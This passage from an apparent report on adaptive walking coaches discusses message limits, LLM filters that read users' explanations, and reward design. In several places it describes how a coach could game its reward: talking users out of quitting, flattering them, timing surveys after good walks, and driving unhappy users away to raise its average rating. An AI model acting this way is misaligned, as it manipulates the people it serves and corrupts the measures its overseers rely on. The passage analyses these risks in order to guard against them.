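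In another test, the versions without probability limits chose good messages but collected too little data to detect their effects reliably. The versions with limits met the target for detecting those effects and still chose better messages than a coach that picked at random.

The simulated workers tired and recovered according to the equations the coach assumed, and none could quit, so these results are weak evidence about people who react differently. The probability limits would still be useful for such people, because a coach that always has some chance of sending each message keeps producing comparisons that could reveal its mistakes.

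### Limits on what the coach may do

A designer can also set limits that the coach cannot learn to override, however much benefit the simulator predicts from another prompt. A message budget might allow ten prompts a week, a quiet period might block all prompts after 8 pm, and a stop command should end all prompts immediately. By contrast, a large enough expected benefit can outweigh the Oralytics penalty for recent messages.

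The drawback of limiting how many prompts a coach can send is that the developer has to choose the limit, and a limit that suits users who habituate withholds useful prompts from those who don't. The developer should also apply the limit during training, so that the coach doesn't come to depend on sending more prompts, as Wang and colleagues' running coach seems to have done.

A limit on the number of messages doesn't restrict their tone, so a coach with only ten messages may learn to make all ten as forceful as possible. A fixed set of messages that people have reviewed prevents this, but it gives up much of the flexibility of a language-model coach.

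Users know things about their own lives that a designer can't, so they should be able to tighten the limits. But someone who is ill or overwhelmed may never open the settings, which is another reason for a coach to pause automatically after several days of silence.

If a conversational coach's reward depends on continued use, training could teach it to talk people out of leaving. Ordinary code should therefore carry out the stop command without passing it to the language model. Some people will stop during a bad week and lose help they would have wanted later, so the app could offer a one-week pause beside the stop button.

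### Letting users explain themselves

A user with a sprained ankle may not want to look for a setting that covers it. In two 2025 papers, *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy* and *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States*, the user can describe the problem instead. A Thompson-sampling coach proposes a message, and a language model reads the description and decides whether to block the message. The language model can't write a message or send one the coach didn't propose.

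All the users were simulated. Each day they were either able or unable to walk, and ChatGPT wrote their explanations, such as "I twisted my ankle". A request for no messages at weekends could work the same way, though the experiments tested only whether users could walk.

In the first paper, among users whose ability to walk changed often, the median user took 920 steps over the study with the language model and 623 without it. In one supposed mistake, the language model allowed a message to a user with anxiety on the grounds that encouragement might help, but the simulator counted this user as unable to walk. A real person with anxiety might have welcomed the suggestion.

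In the second paper, Llama 3 70B made the right decision 99.9% of the time, compared with 92% for Gemma 2 9B and 88% for Llama 3 8B. The two smaller models mostly made mistakes by blocking messages that would have been fine.

The override helped most when users were often unable to walk and strongly disliked messages at those times. In one such case, every user of the ordinary coach dropped out before day 50. When users could nearly always walk, the override made little difference.

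The benefit may not come entirely from understanding the user. The ordinary coach sent too many messages, so blocking any of them gave users time to recover from habituation. Llama 3 70B was the most accurate model, but users took fewer steps with it than with the smaller models, possibly because it blocked fewer messages. Testing a filter that blocks messages at random would show how much of the gain came from reading what users wrote.

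The simulated users also reported every problem as soon as it began. The second paper notes that real people may fall silent just when something serious happens. It suggests asking one question each morning and letting people add more at any time, but even one daily question is a burden. An override can also be too accommodating. The simulated reasons for not walking included tiredness and lack of time, and a coach that gives up whenever users mention these may never help the people who mention them most.

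In their survey, Gazi and colleagues found no study of a live system in which a language model reasoned about a fixed set of actions and chose among them for real users. The published results therefore don't show how often real users would explain themselves, or how they would feel about a coach that misunderstood them.

### Measuring enjoyment and autonomy

A coach rewarded only for steps has no reason to protect anything else. A developer could add a rating of enjoyment or felt autonomy to the reward:

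reward = extra steps + λ × change in rating

Suppose a payment adds 800 steps but lowers enjoyment by half a point, while a friendly prompt adds 200 steps and leaves enjoyment unchanged. The coach chooses the payment unless λ, the number of steps a point of enjoyment is worth, is above 1,200. The developer has to choose λ, because no trial can determine it.

Researchers have begun to measure feelings as well as steps. *Improving Affective Associations With Physical Activity via a Message-Based mHealth Intervention (WalkToJoy)* describes a six-week study that randomised walking suggestions, which came with pictures of cute animals for some participants. The researchers measured the effect of the suggestions on steps over four hours and on a daily report of feelings.

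A coach rewarded for users' ratings of their day may learn to raise those ratings without making walking any more enjoyable. For example, it might send more kitten pictures if they put people in a good mood just before they answer. A language-model coach might learn to flatter people or to ask for a rating only after a good walk. Developers could prevent that selective timing by scheduling surveys at random, outside the coach's control. They could also ask a second set of questions that doesn't affect the reward, and check whether the answers to both sets improve together.

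Missing answers give a coach another way to inflate its score. Suppose six users rate their enjoyment at 6 out of 7 and four annoyed users rate it at 2, for an average of 4.4. If the annoyed users stop answering, the average rises to 6. A coach rewarded for this average would score higher by driving them away, so the developer should count missing answers against the coach or at least report them beside the average.

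Surveys also burden users, and in Gao and colleagues' simulations even a slight burden could make it best never to survey them. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for the year-long HeartSteps II trial, puts motivational messages inside the morning survey so that one interruption serves both purposes. The trial also ends with an interview, which could reveal reactions that nobody thought to ask about in a questionnaire.

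### Following users after the coach stops

A developer can learn something about users' motivation without asking them questions, by turning off the coach and continuing to count their steps. This resembles the free-choice test in the reward experiments, except that it measures walking in daily life instead of work on a puzzle in a laboratory.

Micro-randomised trials are not enough for this purpose. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* explains that they measure short-term responses at particular moments and complement conventional trials, which measure longer-term outcomes. To test for crowding-out, a developer could randomly assign people to receive payments or not, stop the payments and then follow both groups. Six months of follow-up, as in TRIPPA, would be sensible.

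Developers need a comparison group to help them interpret changes in users' behavior. In *Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives*, people walked an average of 2,389 more steps a day after they received goals and rewards, but their daily counts then fell by about 13 steps each day, a drop of about 1,400 steps a day by the end of the 110 days. All the groups had both a goal and a reward, so the overall decline could reflect habituation, fading novelty or the time of year.

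Withdrawal trials also need many people. If average daily step counts vary between people with a standard deviation of 3,000, an 80% chance of detecting a 500-step difference requires about 565 people in each group. Adjusting for how much each person walked beforehand could reduce that to about 200 if the earlier and later counts correlate at 0.8. Even then, the trial would be several times larger than the later HeartSteps trials, though small for a company with hundreds of thousands of users.

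During the test, some people lose prompts or payments that were helping them, and others take off their trackers once the coaching stops. A small payment for wearing the tracker, whatever the step count, could keep more people in the study. This payment would also be a reward, so everyone in both groups should receive it.
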